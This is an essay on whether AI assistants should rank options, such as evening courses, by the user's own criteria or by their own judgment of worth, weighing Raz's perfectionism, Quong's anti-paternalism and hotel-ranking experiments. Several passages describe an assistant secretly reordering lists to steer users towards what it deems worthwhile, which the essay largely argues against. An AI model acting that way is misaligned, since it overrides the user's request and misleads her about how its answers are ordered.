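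Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, compares AI advisers that adapt to each user's values with generic ones that come with a creed, such as utilitarianism or Calvinism. He doubts that many people would choose a generic adviser unless they already leaned towards its creed, and thinks it might even be irrational for them to adopt one that ignored their values. Some people do want a teacher whose values they don't yet share, but they still choose the teacher.

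### What people want from an adviser

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested what people look for in an AI adviser. They gave 121 adults in the US and the UK a standard questionnaire about values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare a presentation for work. For each dilemma, the researchers worked out which option the participant's higher-scoring value favoured. Three chatbots then gave advice. Someone who put caring for others above achievement received this advice about the party:

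| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shares the decision and the reasons | Go | Being there shows you care | 31% |
| Shares only the decision | Go | It helps your reputation | 29% |
| Shares only the reasons | Stay at home | Friendship lasts better if you don't overextend yourself | 40% |

When participants said which adviser they would want to ask, they most often chose the one that argued from their values to the opposite decision. This may favour an assistant that keeps to the user's criteria without simply confirming the order she expects, though shared reasons alone can't explain the result. When two advisers both recommended the decision that the participant's values favoured, the one that shared the participant's reasons did no better than the one that didn't (the gap of about two points was well within chance). Participants seem to have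 liked hearing a different conclusion that they could connect to their own values.

"Decision" here means the option that the questionnaire scores favoured, which participants might not have chosen themselves. The researchers also left out the fourth combination, in which the adviser shares neither the decision nor the reasons. That would have been the closest to an assistant that ranks by values the user doesn't share, so the study can't show how people would respond to one.

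The study does bear on authorisation. Participants then considered new tasks, such as answering a hostile public comment or screening job candidates, and could now refuse all three advisers. They did so in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted and in 38% when it would act for them on the same tasks. The choices were hypothetical, but the gap is large, and it appeared even though one adviser had matched both the participant's values and the decision they favoured. Park and colleagues conclude that sharing someone's values is not the same as having permission to act for them. The result also suggests that people are less protective of their authority when an adviser gives advice, which includes lists, than when it acts for them.

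### Goals that the user might not endorse

Both arguments rely on the user's stated criteria, which she might reject if she thought harder. Someone who asks for the cheapest course may have forgotten that she gave up on the last cheap one after two weeks.

Thaler and Sunstein say nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". This standard seems to offer a way to correct her without imposing an outsider's values. Sunstein thinks it works well in two large classes of cases. Some people have clear preferences and need help satisfying them, while others have a self-control problem, which many of them readily admit, and welcome help with it.

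The economist Robert Sugden objects that the standard assumes each person has a rational agent with consistent preferences inside a faulty psychology, so that removing the errors would reveal what she really wants. He sees no good reason to believe in this inner agent. Someone may want cake when it is in front of her and fruit when it isn't, without making a mistake in either case. More information and closer attention needn't settle which she prefers, because she may know everything about cake and still want it more when she sees it.

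Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about AI design in *Full-Stack Alignment*. They object that records of people's choices mix values with impulse, social pressure and addiction. Some theorists respond by "laundering" preferences, counting only those a person would have with full information and no bias. But someone must then decide what full information is and which conditions distort a choice, and the preferences themselves don't determine either.

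If Sugden is right, the objection to stated goals loses some of its force, because the user may have no truer goals that the stated ones could misrepresent. The argument from knowledge is also weaker, since the user can't have superior knowledge of preferences that don't exist. The argument from authorisation is much less affected. An assistant can follow a request for cheap courses without supposing that the user has a deep and stable preference for them, just as a shop can sell someone a cake. It can also remind her why she left the last cheap course and let her decide whether that matters.

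Some designers try to infer what people want from their behavior rather than from their stated goals. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) examined this approach on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes and shares. In a preregistered audit, they compared its selections with a feed that put the newest posts first. The algorithm amplified emotionally charged posts that attacked the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. An earlier version of the study reports that users didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm chose.

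The researchers also explored ranking posts by users' stated preferences. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content but may have reinforced echo chambers. Ranking by clicks and ranking by stated preferences are both meant to give users what they want, so the comparison is a reason to trust what people say over what they click, but it doesn't test ranking by worth. A perfectionist might add that echo chambers are what one should expect from giving people what they ask for. Users may also answer a question about a post without reflecting carefully, so their stated preferences may still differ from what they would endorse after more thought.

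### When disagreement helps the user

Even a user with settled preferences can make mistakes in applying them. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) models a user who has a true ranking of the options but sometimes misjudges it. The assistant shortlists the options at the top of its own ranking, and the user picks the one that looks best to her. The paper proves that an assistant whose ranking differs from hers may then serve her better than one with the same ranking.

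The paper's opening example is about driving routes, but it works as well with courses. Suppose that by the user's own criteria Greek is best, pottery second and the quiz third. One time in ten she mistakes pottery for the best, and she makes no other mistakes. The assistant shows her two courses.

| Assistant's shortlist | Chance that she picks Greek |
| --- | --- |
| None: she sees all three | 90% |
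| Greek and pottery (agrees with her ranking) | 90% |
| Greek and the quiz (ranks pottery last) | 100% |
| Pottery and the quiz (ranks Greek last) | 0% |

The assistant that agrees with her leaves in pottery, the one course she might confuse with Greek. The assistant that wrongly ranks pottery last removes it. Song and colleagues show that when only the user's favourite has any value to her, the best assistant puts the favourite first and reverses her order for everything else. Disagreement always helps her when it concerns the least valuable options and always harms her when it moves her favourite down. Other disagreements tend to harm her if she is very unreliable or if the swapped options are both close to the top.

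An assistant might usually show Greek and the quiz but sometimes leave out Greek by mistake. When it includes Greek, it saves her from a mistake she would have made one time in ten, but when it leaves Greek out, she ends up with pottery. She therefore gains on average only if it leaves out Greek less than one time in ten. That is, it has to be wrong about her favourite less often than she is, which brings back the argument from knowledge. An assistant that put Greek first because it rates Homer highly would help this user only by luck.

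The theorem shows that serving someone's goals isn't the same as copying her ranking. An assistant that knew she confused Greek with pottery could leave out pottery for her sake, and its order would still be instrumental. It may do this if she asked for two suggestions, but if she asked what courses there are, it would be withholding part of the answer. The model covers which options make the shortlist and assumes that their order has no effect of its own. It also assumes that each user has a true ranking, which Sugden disputes.

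Song and colleagues also consider one assistant that serves many people. If 99% of users have one set of preferences and 1% have the opposite, the assistant that creates the most value overall follows the majority's preferences entirely. The minority can then end up worse off than if they had chosen without it. An assistant that ranked options by worth in the same order for everyone would have the same problem, unless the same things were good for everyone.

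### The self she is and the self she wants to be

The user who in January wanted to learn a language and in September asks for quiz training has stated both goals herself. Telling the assistant to use her own criteria therefore doesn't settle which goal it should order the options by.

Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. He imagines an adviser that keeps one model of the user as she is and another of the person she aspires to be, and gives advice meant to bring the two closer. A lapsed vegetarian on a homestay asks whether to eat the meat dish that her host has offered. The adviser appeals to her vegetarian ideals, and she replies that she doesn't recognise herself in the description. Lang sees three possible explanations:

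- The adviser's models were wrong from the start.
- The models were right, but her values have since changed.
- The models are still right, and she is deceiving herself or making excuses.

If she says she never held these ideals, that suggests the models were wrong, and if she says she no longer holds them, that suggests her values have changed. But people also say both things when they are making excuses. An adviser that keeps to her old values ("drops anchor") may prevent her from changing, while one that accepts every revision ("chases the horizon") may indulge her weakness of will.

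Lang thinks the adviser should normally side with the values the user has endorsed after deliberation. Huckleberry Finn is an exception, because he helps Jim escape from slavery while believing it is wrong, and his impulse is better than his principle. So Lang proposes "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user give each other reasons. If the user drops a value suddenly and without much explanation, the adviser asks for more justification than it would for a small change with an obvious cause. It doesn't veto her choices, but it won't revise its picture of her until she has given some support for the change.

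This may suit someone who has signed up for a moral coach, and Lang assumes that people adopt these advisers voluntarily. It is too demanding for someone who wants a list of quiz classes. She hasn't asked the assistant to hold her to the resolutions she made in January, and she shouldn't have to defend a change of mind to get an answer. The argument from authorisation would support a milder version, in which the assistant lists the quiz classes in the order she asked for and mentions that she had been hoping to learn a language. The reminder helps if she has forgotten, and it takes her a few seconds to read if she has changed her mind.

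### Simple measures and richer values

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a process, value capture, that could corrupt a user's criteria even if the assistant follows them perfectly. A person starts with rich values that are hard to put into words, then enters a setting where she finds a simplified version of them, usually a number. She gradually comes to reason with the simplified version instead. For example, someone buys a step counter to get healthier and ends up caring about steps. Nguyen also discusses law school applicants, who once had to work out what they wanted from a legal education. Many now assume the best school is the one at the top of the published rankings.

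Edelman and colleagues describe a similar drift inside organisations. A user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric for the recommender system, then a count of daily active users for the company, and then quarterly revenue for the market.

Instrumental ranking is open to this danger because some criteria, such as price and travel time, are much easier to state and measure than others, such as the pleasure of finally reading a line of Homer. After a few terms of such lists, the user may come to think of an evening class as something to get cheaply. Her stated criteria would then be a poor guide to what she used to care about, and the assistant would have helped to make them so. Her consent doesn't remove the problem, since she agreed to each list without foreseeing their combined effect on her values.

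Ranking by worth may not solve the problem of value capture. An assistant that scored every course for intellectual depth would also replace a rich value with a simple one, and it would do so in the same way for millions of people. Nguyen objects to captured values partly because they come ready-made, while people need values that fit their own lives and that they can adjust as they go.

An instrumental assistant can do more to keep the criteria open to revision. Edelman and colleagues imagine one that helps a user who asks about health to see that she means vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. With the user choosing an evening course, the assistant could ask what she enjoyed about the last class she took. It could also describe Greek as "£120, 40 minutes away, with homework every week" instead of giving it a score of 0.54. She can see what that description leaves out and ask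 about it, which is harder to do with a score.

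## What is the case for ordering by worth, and how far does it reach?

Someone can accept the arguments from knowledge and authorisation and still think that studying Greek is a better use of an evening than a pub quiz. Perfectionists want institutions to act on such judgments, and the best-known liberal argument for allowing this comes from Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). According to a British Academy memoir, Raz eventually rejected the label "perfectionism", but philosophers still use it for his argument.

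### Raz's argument from autonomy

Jonathan Quong, one of Raz's main critics, summarises the argument in an interview with Marshall, in *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*. It has five steps:

1. Under modern conditions, a central part of a good life is being at least part author of it, through a succession of free choices.
2. This takes the mental ability to understand one's choices, an adequate range of different options, and independence from coercion and manipulation.
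3. Autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good.
4. Political action should enable people to pursue good lives.
5. So the state should promote valuable options and discourage worthless ones, for example through subsidies and taxes, but it shouldn't coerce or manipulate people into choosing well.

In *Taking Raz Seriously*, Penner explains the second step by saying that when all three conditions hold, we can reasonably ask a person what she has made of her life. It would be unfair to ask this of Raz's man in the pit, who has fallen into a hole and has enough food and water to survive. Nobody is coercing him, but his only choices are trivial.

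Raz's test for an adequate range of options is whether they let a person use, over a lifetime, the capacities that people have an innate drive to use. People have drives to move around, stimulate their senses, engage their imagination and affections, and occupy their minds. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, objects that an Old Order Amish community would pass this test, although it presumably gives its members too few options for autonomy. The test also covers a whole life, so it can't show that anyone should spend Tuesday evenings studying Greek, and a user who already reads philosophy at work may need pottery more.

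The third step is the most disputed. Raz discusses someone who wants to count pebbles on a beach because he thinks it is good in some way. Raz holds that it isn't, so doing it adds nothing to the man's life, even if he chose it freely. Wall mostly agrees, but he thinks the man might benefit somewhat simply from doing what he wants. He also thinks having a worthless option can be good for someone who deliberately turns it down. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy*, a chapter on this part of Raz's book, concludes that Raz's claims about the value of autonomy and about bad options not mattering are too strong. These doubts give a perfectionist assistant some reason to keep worthless options on the list, even if it puts them last.

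### From subsidies to lists

Raz's conclusion is about which options exist. A government that subsidises evening classes can keep a Greek course open, but an assistant that moves Greek from third place to first creates no course and closes none. To apply the argument to lists, a perfectionist has to add at least three claims:

- The order of a list affects the range of options that a person really has.
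- The assistant shares responsibility for that range.
- Using the order to draw people towards better options isn't manipulation.

The claim about range is plausible for long lists. Suppose a city has 2,000 evening courses and nobody reads past the first 20. An assistant that filled those 20 places with quiz nights would leave its users with a poor range. But with three courses on one screen, the user has the same range in any order. Even for the long list, the argument supports a varied top 20 but not putting any particular course first.

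As for responsibility, Raz thinks we all have a duty to secure the conditions of autonomy for others, and a company whose assistant advises millions of people might share that duty. A perfectionist could also appeal to Raz's theory of authority, which says that someone normally has authority over you if you would follow the reasons that apply to you better by obeying that person than by using your own judgment. Quong accepts this for a doctor who gives orders to bystanders at an accident. But he also imagines an aunt who correctly thinks that you should stop watching repeats of a sitcom and learn chess. Being right gives her no authority over how you spend your time, because the choice affects nobody else. The same applies to an assistant that is right about Greek.

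Quong argues that Raz is inconsistent about manipulation, because even the subsidies Raz allows are manipulative. Quong takes his account of manipulation from Robert Nozick, as Billingham (2017) explains in *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong's Internal Conception of Political Liberalism*. On this account, you manipulate someone if you deliberately change her situation to get her to choose something she otherwise wouldn't, and she would have preferred her original situation. Taxpayers would rather keep their money than have the government spend it on making opera cheaper, so an opera subsidy manipulates them by this account.

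Ordering a list takes nobody's money, but it can still be manipulative in Nozick's sense. If the user asks for cheap, nearby courses and the assistant moves Greek to the top so that she will choose it, she would presumably have preferred the list she asked for. If she only asks what courses there are and doesn't care about the order, she has no such preference, so putting Greek first isn't manipulative in this sense.

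Raz's defenders can reply that without the subsidies some people would lack the options that others owe them, so taxpayers have no right to the situation they prefer. Billingham thinks this answers Quong if people really would lack those options. The reply doesn't help the assistant here, because the user can see all three courses anyway.

Quong has another worry, which is more serious for assistants than for governments. Raz opposes locking people up for making worthless choices because prison also keeps them from good ones. Quong imagines a government that instead hypnotises its citizens so that they never think of watching a Michael Bay film. They lose only a bad option, and Quong doubts that Raz's argument rules this out. No government can do this, but an assistant comes close if it leaves quizzes out of its answers to a user who relies on it to find out what is on.

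### Why worth gives tiers and not a full order

Even if an assistant is permitted to order options by worth, it may not be able to. Raz and many other perfectionists think that some good ways of life are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal. If Greek and pottery are incommensurable, the assistant can't put either first on the basis of worth. Nozick thought that such gaps in the ranking of values are where people express their individuality. On his view, the user can shape her life by choosing between Greek and pottery, and an assistant that invents a ranking interferes with that choice.

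Steven Wall, who is himself a perfectionist, has proposed a restricted principle of state neutrality, which he explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. To the extent that a state aims to promote the good, it should be neutral in its support for two or more ideals of the good when three conditions hold:

- The ideals are eligible for people who live in that society.
- Some people there hold them.
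- Reason can't rank them as better or worse than one another.

*Political perfectionism and spheres of state neutrality* also makes a perfectionist case for state neutrality, so one can reject a general duty of neutrality and still support neutrality in some areas.

The principle is easy to adapt to evening courses, though a course isn't a whole ideal of the good. Greek and pottery are both open to the user, both have enthusiasts, and we are supposing that reason can't rank them, so an assistant that orders by worth shouldn't favour either. It has to go back to the user's criteria, such as price, which puts Greek first, or travel time, which puts pottery first. The principle allows this because it only restricts attempts to promote the good.

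Suppose a fourth course, in counting pebbles, costs £40 and is ten minutes away. It is cheaper and nearer than the other three, so it beats them on the user's criteria and an instrumental list would start with it. Restricted neutrality doesn't cover it, because there are rational grounds for ranking it below Greek and pottery, and Raz's argument gives the assistant a reason to put it last.

This is the clearest case for ordering by worth, but such cases are rare. Most users who ask for an evening course want to learn something or enjoy themselves, even if they mention only price and distance. An assistant that ranked pebble counting lower because of this would still be serving the user's goals. Ordering by worth differs from ordering by the user's goals only if the user would be content to count pebbles.

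The quiz is harder to place, because a quiz team is also a group of friends. Mang (2013), in *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*, defends a perfectionism based on judgments about what is good or bad "for most, if not all, people". He thinks it is beyond reasonable doubt that human relationships contribute to a good life for most people and that addiction to hard drugs harms most people. We can't tell from these judgments whether friendship matters more than understanding. By this standard, the three original courses belong in the same tier and only pebble counting ranks lower.

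That leaves most of the order undecided. Four courses can be ordered in 24 ways, six of which put pebble counting last. If there are ten courses and one is worthless, 362,880 orders put it last.

Gerald Gaus, whose arguments for neutrality Mang discusses, objects that people who share values can still weigh them differently. For example, people may all value health but disagree about whether the pleasure of smoking is worth the damage. Mang replies that a government can promote many valuable ways of life without ranking them. It can fund a theatre and a swimming pool in the same year. But an assistant can't put both Greek and pottery first on a list, so this reply works less well for lists than for public spending.

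A tier that suits most people may also be wrong for a particular user. Wall describes a man who has organised his life around family farming. Continuing to farm is a "vital option" for him, meaning that he needs it to live the life he has chosen, even if other work would be just as good for someone starting afresh. A woman who has captained a quiz team for twenty years may need the quiz in the same way. An assistant would have to know this about her to rank the quiz by its worth to her.

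### Respecting people and respecting their views

Many philosophers think a state that promotes a disputed view of the good fails to respect citizens who reasonably reject it. Charles Larmore holds that we respect people by engaging their capacity to respond to reasons, so political principles should be as justifiable to them as to us. If people disagree about the good, the state should argue from common ground. Perfectionists reply that people can change their minds, and that a government can respect someone's ability to reason while telling her she has reached the wrong conclusion.

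Martha Nussbaum thinks this separates people from their views too sharply. She argues that beliefs about the good are often so central to people's search for meaning that a government that denigrates those beliefs treats the people who hold them as less than equals. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that not every belief is part of someone's identity. An assistant that ranks pottery above a quiz will rarely involve beliefs that important, though it might if it ranked a Bible study group against a class on atheist philosophy. So Nussbaum's objection is stronger for religious and political options than for most hobbies.

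The answer also depends on how reasonable a view has to be to deserve this respect. If any sincere attempt to find meaning is enough, the assistant shouldn't put an astrology course below astronomy on grounds of worth. If people must also respond to evidence, astrology probably doesn't qualify. The looser standard is hard to reconcile with Larmore's idea that we respect people for their capacity to respond to reasons.

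The perfectionist reply seems sound, but it creates a problem for a perfectionist assistant. It depends on the state justifying its support for an ideal by giving citizens valid reasons. If the assistant puts Greek first on a list without explaining why, it gives the user no reason for the order and doesn't engage her judgment, so it fails by the standard perfectionists themselves propose.

### Treating adults as poor judges of their own good

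Quong's main objection would apply even if the assistant explained its order. By his definition, you act paternalistically if you try to benefit someone at least partly because you think she would make a bad decision if left to herself. This can happen without coercion. In one of his examples, which Billingham retells, a woman expects her boyfriend to watch football instead of finishing a conference paper, so she offers to take him to his favourite restaurant if he finishes it. Quong thinks treating competent adults this way is presumptively wrong because it denies their status as free and equal people, though strong enough reasons can defeat the presumption.

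Quong therefore asks perfectionists why people wouldn't make good choices without their help. The same question applies to lists. If the user could read full descriptions of the courses in order of price, why wouldn't she choose Greek if it was best for her? A perfectionist might give several answers:

- She is easily tempted by undemanding fun. This is a negative judgment about her, so acting on it for her sake is paternalistic.
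- She doesn't know what the Greek course offers. But then the assistant can tell her, and it doesn't have to put Greek first.
- The course will close unless more people join, and its existence benefits everyone. Acting on this needn't be paternalistic, because even people who choose perfectly well can fail to pay for public goods. But Quong thinks few of the goods that perfectionists want to subsidise are really public goods, since most can exclude people and have limited room. The same is true of an evening class.

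Matthew Kramer defends subsidies by comparing them to a shopkeeper's prices. The shopkeeper considers what customers are inclined to buy, but doesn't judge them incapable of running their lives. Billingham thinks this misses Quong's point. The girlfriend also knows that her boyfriend can work. Her offer is paternalistic because she expects him to choose badly and changes his incentives for his own good. An assistant that puts Greek first for the user's sake acts more like the girlfriend than the shopkeeper.

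Volberg (2015), in *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing*, argues that Quong's account makes impossible demands if we also have a duty to reduce wrongdoing. Perfectionists also reply that everyone makes mistakes and that saying so is no insult. When a state enforces a sound but disputed view of justice, it too assumes that some citizens are mistaken, and few people think this denies their equal status. However, an assistant doesn't have to correct anyone's taste in evening classes, whereas a state has to enforce some view of justice. A slightly better hobby also seems too small a benefit to defeat Quong's presumption. The objection doesn't apply when the user has asked for a judgment of worth.

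The assistant's judgment may be mistaken too. Critics of political perfectionism argue that governments are too incompetent to promote the good, or that people in power have false beliefs about it. Perfectionists reply that incompetent governments would also be bad at enforcing justice, and that legal rights can limit abuses of power. An assistant's errors about worth are harder to catch than its errors about price, because the user can look up the fee for a Greek course but not whether Greek is better than pottery.

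Perfectionists have a stronger case for moving worthless options down than for moving the best one up. If an activity improves someone's life only when she endorses it, steering a reluctant user towards studying Greek may do her no good. But Thomas Hurka has argued that when the state discourages a worthless activity, people are still free to choose among the others by their own values. An assistant that puts pebble counting last leaves its user the same freedom. It is also less likely to be wrong in judging pebble counting worthless than in judging Greek better than pottery.

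### One adviser for millions of people

A friend who recommends Greek to everyone influences a few people. If a million people ask the same assistant about evening courses and the order of its list changes the choice of one in fifty, it moves 20,000 people in the same direction. Ronald Dworkin accepted that other people's examples and enthusiasms inevitably shape our ideas about how to live. But he thought that these influences should grow out of the free decisions of millions of people, and that political majorities shouldn't impose them. His objection seems to apply at least as strongly to a company, which can't claim a majority's support.

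Philipp Koralus develops a similar worry about AI in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*. He agrees that people need help with the growing number of decisions they face, but he thinks AI systems that steered people for the sake of their welfare could lead to "a kind of soft totalitarianism".

Koralus's main argument is that an AI that steers people makes it harder for societies to learn. Markets and sciences correct their mistakes because many people try different things and respond to what happens. An AI that steers people has a view of the world built in, so people are less likely to try the options it rates badly and discover that it was wrong. If an assistant always put quizzes last, fewer people would join quiz teams and find out what they were missing. There would be less evidence to correct the ranking.

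A perfectionist could avoid uniformity by giving different users different orders, but Koralus thinks such personalised steering is harder for the public to notice and debate. If one person sees a warning about sugar and her neighbour doesn't, they have no shared experience to discuss. People also have an incentive to exploit fixed criteria, and agencies already sell help with appearing in ChatGPT's answers. If an assistant favoured courses that enlarged the mind, the quiz league would probably start advertising its quizzes as mind-enlarging.

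Koralus also asks whom the AI works for. A health agency can put gruesome warnings on cigarettes, but he doubts that anyone would buy an AI agent that showed them warnings they disliked. He concludes that many AI nudges only make sense if someone other than the user controls the system. This goes a little too far, because people do pay personal trainers to tell them things they don't want to hear, though they choose the trainer and know what they are paying for.

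Defenders of steering often say that it is unavoidable, since some option has to come first. Koralus replies that the layout of an old city affects where people walk even if nobody planned it, so urban planning isn't inevitable just because every layout has effects. Similarly, some course has to be at the top of the list, but that doesn't mean anyone has to choose it for its worth.

Koralus's argument depends on steering having a large effect, but he offers no measurements of AI systems that steer. He also cites a study that found no evidence that nudges work after adjusting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. If order has little effect on what people choose, the threat he describes is smaller, but perfectionists also have less to gain from ordering by worth.

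Koralus's alternative is an AI that behaves like a good philosophy tutor. The tutor's views influence which questions she raises, but she isn't trying to convert the student, who may consider all the questions and still disagree with her. An assistant could likewise list the courses by price and ask, "Which of these would you still be glad you had done in a year?" Its idea of a worthwhile evening would influence the question, but the user could answer it in her own way. He also wants people to own their AI systems and be able to choose between competing ones.

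### Comparing the assistant with the state

Raz and his critics were writing about governments. An AI assistant differs from a government in several ways, some of which make ordering by worth easier to justify.

| | State | Assistant | Case for ordering by worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consent | Most citizens are born into it | Users usually choose it, though an employer may choose for them | Stronger |
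| Ease of exit | Leaving means moving abroad | Users can ignore the list or close the app | Stronger |
| Rivals | One government at a time | Several companies compete | Stronger, if their assistants differ |
| Accountability | Voters and courts can overrule it | Customers can leave, and regulators may step in | Weaker |
| Visibility | A subsidy usually appears in a public budget | A list needn't show why an option comes first | Weaker |

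Consent may be the assistant's largest advantage over the state. One version of the neutrality principle only forbids the state to promote the good without the consent of the people under its authority. A state can hardly get consent from every citizen, but an assistant can ask each user. However, a user who agrees to use an assistant hasn't thereby agreed to let it rank options by worth.

Having many competing assistants may help less than one would expect. Koralus warns that models trained on the same data can be highly correlated. If every popular assistant rates Greek above quizzes, a user who switches assistants will get the same advice.

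The state has the advantage on accountability. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper about designing AI to support human flourishing, asks who has the standing to define flourishing, and who is owed accountability if such systems fail or disadvantage certain groups. It mentions individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates to define it, but doesn't choose between them. Democratic governments have at least a partial answer to both questions, because citizens can vote out the people who decide what to subsidise.

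People may also become closer to their assistants than to their governments. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* suggests that an assistant could act as a trusted mentor, friend or adviser. Wall argues that unjustified interference with a person's options does more damage when it comes from a spouse or employer than from a stranger or distant government, because it also affects a relationship that matters to that person. If people come to rely on assistants as they rely on friends, an assistant that secretly orders options by worth could do more harm than an unwelcome arts subsidy.

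The advantages of consent, exit and competition all depend on the user knowing how the list is ordered. If she thinks it is ordered by price and distance, she can't consent to a ranking by worth, and she has no reason to ignore it or try another assistant. If the assistant tells her "I've put these in order of how worthwhile I think they are", she can ask it to sort them by price instead.

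## How much does position change what people choose?

An assistant that puts Greek first influences the user only if the placement makes her more likely to choose it. People choose options near the top of a list more often, but that alone doesn't show that position matters, because whoever made the list has usually tried to put the best options there.

Suppose half the users who see a Greek course at the top of a list choose it. They might be following the order, or Greek might suit them best, which is why the assistant put it there. Randomizing the order for each user separates these explanations, because the users who see Greek first are then no different, on average, from those who see it last. If 50% choose Greek when it comes first and 35% when it comes last, the 15-point gap is due to position.

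Companies that train recommendation systems on clicks face the same problem. *What to Edit Next* (2026) describes a conversational image editor that shows users three suggestions for what to do next. Its designers compare the suggestion a user clicks only with the ones above it, because the user may not have seen the ones below. They acknowledge that this reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

### Hotels in random order

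Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, analysed 166,036 hotel searches on the travel website Expedia over eight months in 2012 and 2013. In about two-thirds of them, customers saw Expedia's usual ranking, which takes account of past clicks and purchases, the hotel's price and quality, and how well it fits the customer. In the rest, Expedia showed the hotels in random order. The average search displayed 27 hotels with their prices, star ratings and review scores, and customers could click on a hotel to learn more.

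The table compares hotels near the top of the shuffled lists with similar hotels in position 21 or lower.

| Position | Chance of a click | Chance of a booking after a click |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–5 | 6.2 points higher | No difference |
| 6–10 | 2.7 points higher | 0.1 points lower |
| 11–15 | 1.4 points higher | 0.1 points lower |
| 16–20 | 0.8 points higher | 0.2 points lower |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. Customers were much more likely to click on a hotel near the top, but once they had clicked, they were no more likely to book it. Under Expedia's usual ranking, by contrast, customers who clicked on a higher hotel were also more likely to book it, because the higher hotels were better. Someone with only those data would have wrongly concluded that position affects bookings even after a click.

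Hotels lower in the shuffled list still got fewer bookings, because fewer people looked at them. Each step down reduced the chance of a click and the chance of a booking by roughly 4% of their respective averages. If the same holds for courses, the order of three short descriptions should matter little to a user who reads all three, but the order of 2,000 courses could matter a lot.

Expedia released only searches with at least one click, and it included a disproportionate number that ended in a booking. The data therefore leave out anyone who looked at a shuffled list and left without clicking, and they can't show how often people book overall. Ursu argues that comparisons between positions in the shuffled lists are still sound.

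Ursu also used a model of how people search to estimate the position effect in dollars. The journal version, *The Power of Rankings* (2018), puts the average at $1.92 per position. Earlier studies of online hotel searches, which did not randomize the order of listings, produced estimates as high as $35. AI agents that search on a person's behalf also inspect lower listings less often, though Wadi and Ma (2026) found a smaller effect for them than for people.

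### Why people favour the top

Position could affect choices in at least three ways:

- Looking further takes effort, so people examine fewer of the options lower down.
- People stop once they find something good enough, and they usually come to the top options first.
- People infer that an option is at the top because it is better than the rest.

Stopping early can be sensible. Suppose the user rates each course out of ten after reading its description. Before reading, she thinks a course is equally likely to be a 4, a 6 or an 8. She reads about pottery first and gives it a 6. The next course has a one-in-three chance of being an 8, which is two points better, so the expected gain from reading about it is about 0.67 points. If reading another description is as much trouble to her as losing one point, she should stop and take pottery. If she had rated the first course 4, the expected gain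 would have been two points, and she should have read on.

If Greek is in fact an 8, she takes Greek when it comes first and pottery when pottery comes first. The order determines her choice, although she makes no mistake and doesn't think the best course is at the top. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) cites laboratory research by Caplin, Dean and Martin, which found that many choices from lists fit this kind of one-by-one search.

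Ursu used Expedia's advertisements to test whether customers favor hotels near the top of the page to save effort or because they infer that those hotels are better. Expedia usually reserves the 5th, 11th, 17th and 23rd positions for advertisements offering an unnamed hotel at a discount. When an advertisement takes fifth place, the hotel that Expedia ranks fifth appears sixth. Customers were less likely to click on a hotel that an advertisement had pushed down. Ursu concludes that they were avoiding effort, since they had no reason to think worse of the hotel. That seems a little hasty, because a customer who assumes that hotels get worse down the page might not adjust for the advertisements.

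Random ordering doesn't rule out inference either, because Expedia's customers didn't know that the order was random. Fong, Natan and Pantle (2024), in *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings*, therefore ran an experiment in which they told some participants that it was. Each of 961 Americans chose one product from each of ten lists of ten. Every product carried two bonuses in points, which the researchers converted into money at the end. The first bonus averaged about 20 points and was visible in the list. The second averaged about 40 points and varied much more, but participants had to click on the product and pay one point to see it.

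| What participants saw | Did they know how it was ordered? | Value of moving up one place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random order | Yes | 0.3 points |
| Random order | No | 0.3 points |
| Products with larger hidden bonuses mostly near the top | No | 0.55 points |

The last column shows the increase in the visible bonus that would have raised people's chance of clicking on a product as much as moving it up one place did.

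People who knew the order was random still favoured the top products, so they can't have done so because they thought those products were better. Fong and colleagues attribute the preference to the effort of scrolling and the habit of reading from the top down. If neither mattered, these participants should have started with the product that had the largest visible bonus, but they did so in only 44% of rounds. At least half of all rounds ended after a single click, so people very often took the first product they opened.

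Moving up a place was worth almost twice as much when the order was informative as when it was random. The difference was absent in the first round, so participants must have learned from experience that the top products were better. They showed no sign of bringing that belief from ordinary online shopping, since people who didn't know the order was random behaved like those who did.

In a second experiment, Fong and colleagues switched from the informative order to a random one without telling participants, who kept favouring the top for several rounds. The researchers also estimated what would happen if a platform suddenly moved the two worst products to the top. A model without learning predicted that consumers would lose 3.3% of the benefit they got from choosing, while one that included learning predicted a loss of 0.84%, because people would learn to avoid the top.

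An assistant that has put good-value courses first for a year has given the user a reason to trust its first suggestion. If it then starts ranking courses by its own judgment of their worth without telling her, it will benefit from trust it earned by following her criteria. She may also take longer to notice than the participants, who found out a product's hidden bonus as soon as they clicked on it and got a new list a few seconds later. She might attend Greek for a whole term and never learn how much she would have enjoyed pottery.

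Schleef gives some further reason to doubt that people can judge a ranking well. He asked people to choose from lists of lotteries, some ordered by their own preferences and others by a compromise between those preferences and the cost to an imaginary platform. People favoured the top of both kinds of list, though they went further down the compromised ones. On average, they were willing to pay something to have their own preferences determine the order, but the amount had little to do with how much they stood to gain.

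### A model of position

Economists often describe such choices with a logit model, which gives each option a chance of being chosen that depends on its appeal and its position:

P(option i) = exp(uᵢ + bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ + bⱼ)

Here u is the option's appeal to the chooser, b is the bonus it gets from its position, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The sum in the denominator covers every option on the list, so the chances add up to 100%.

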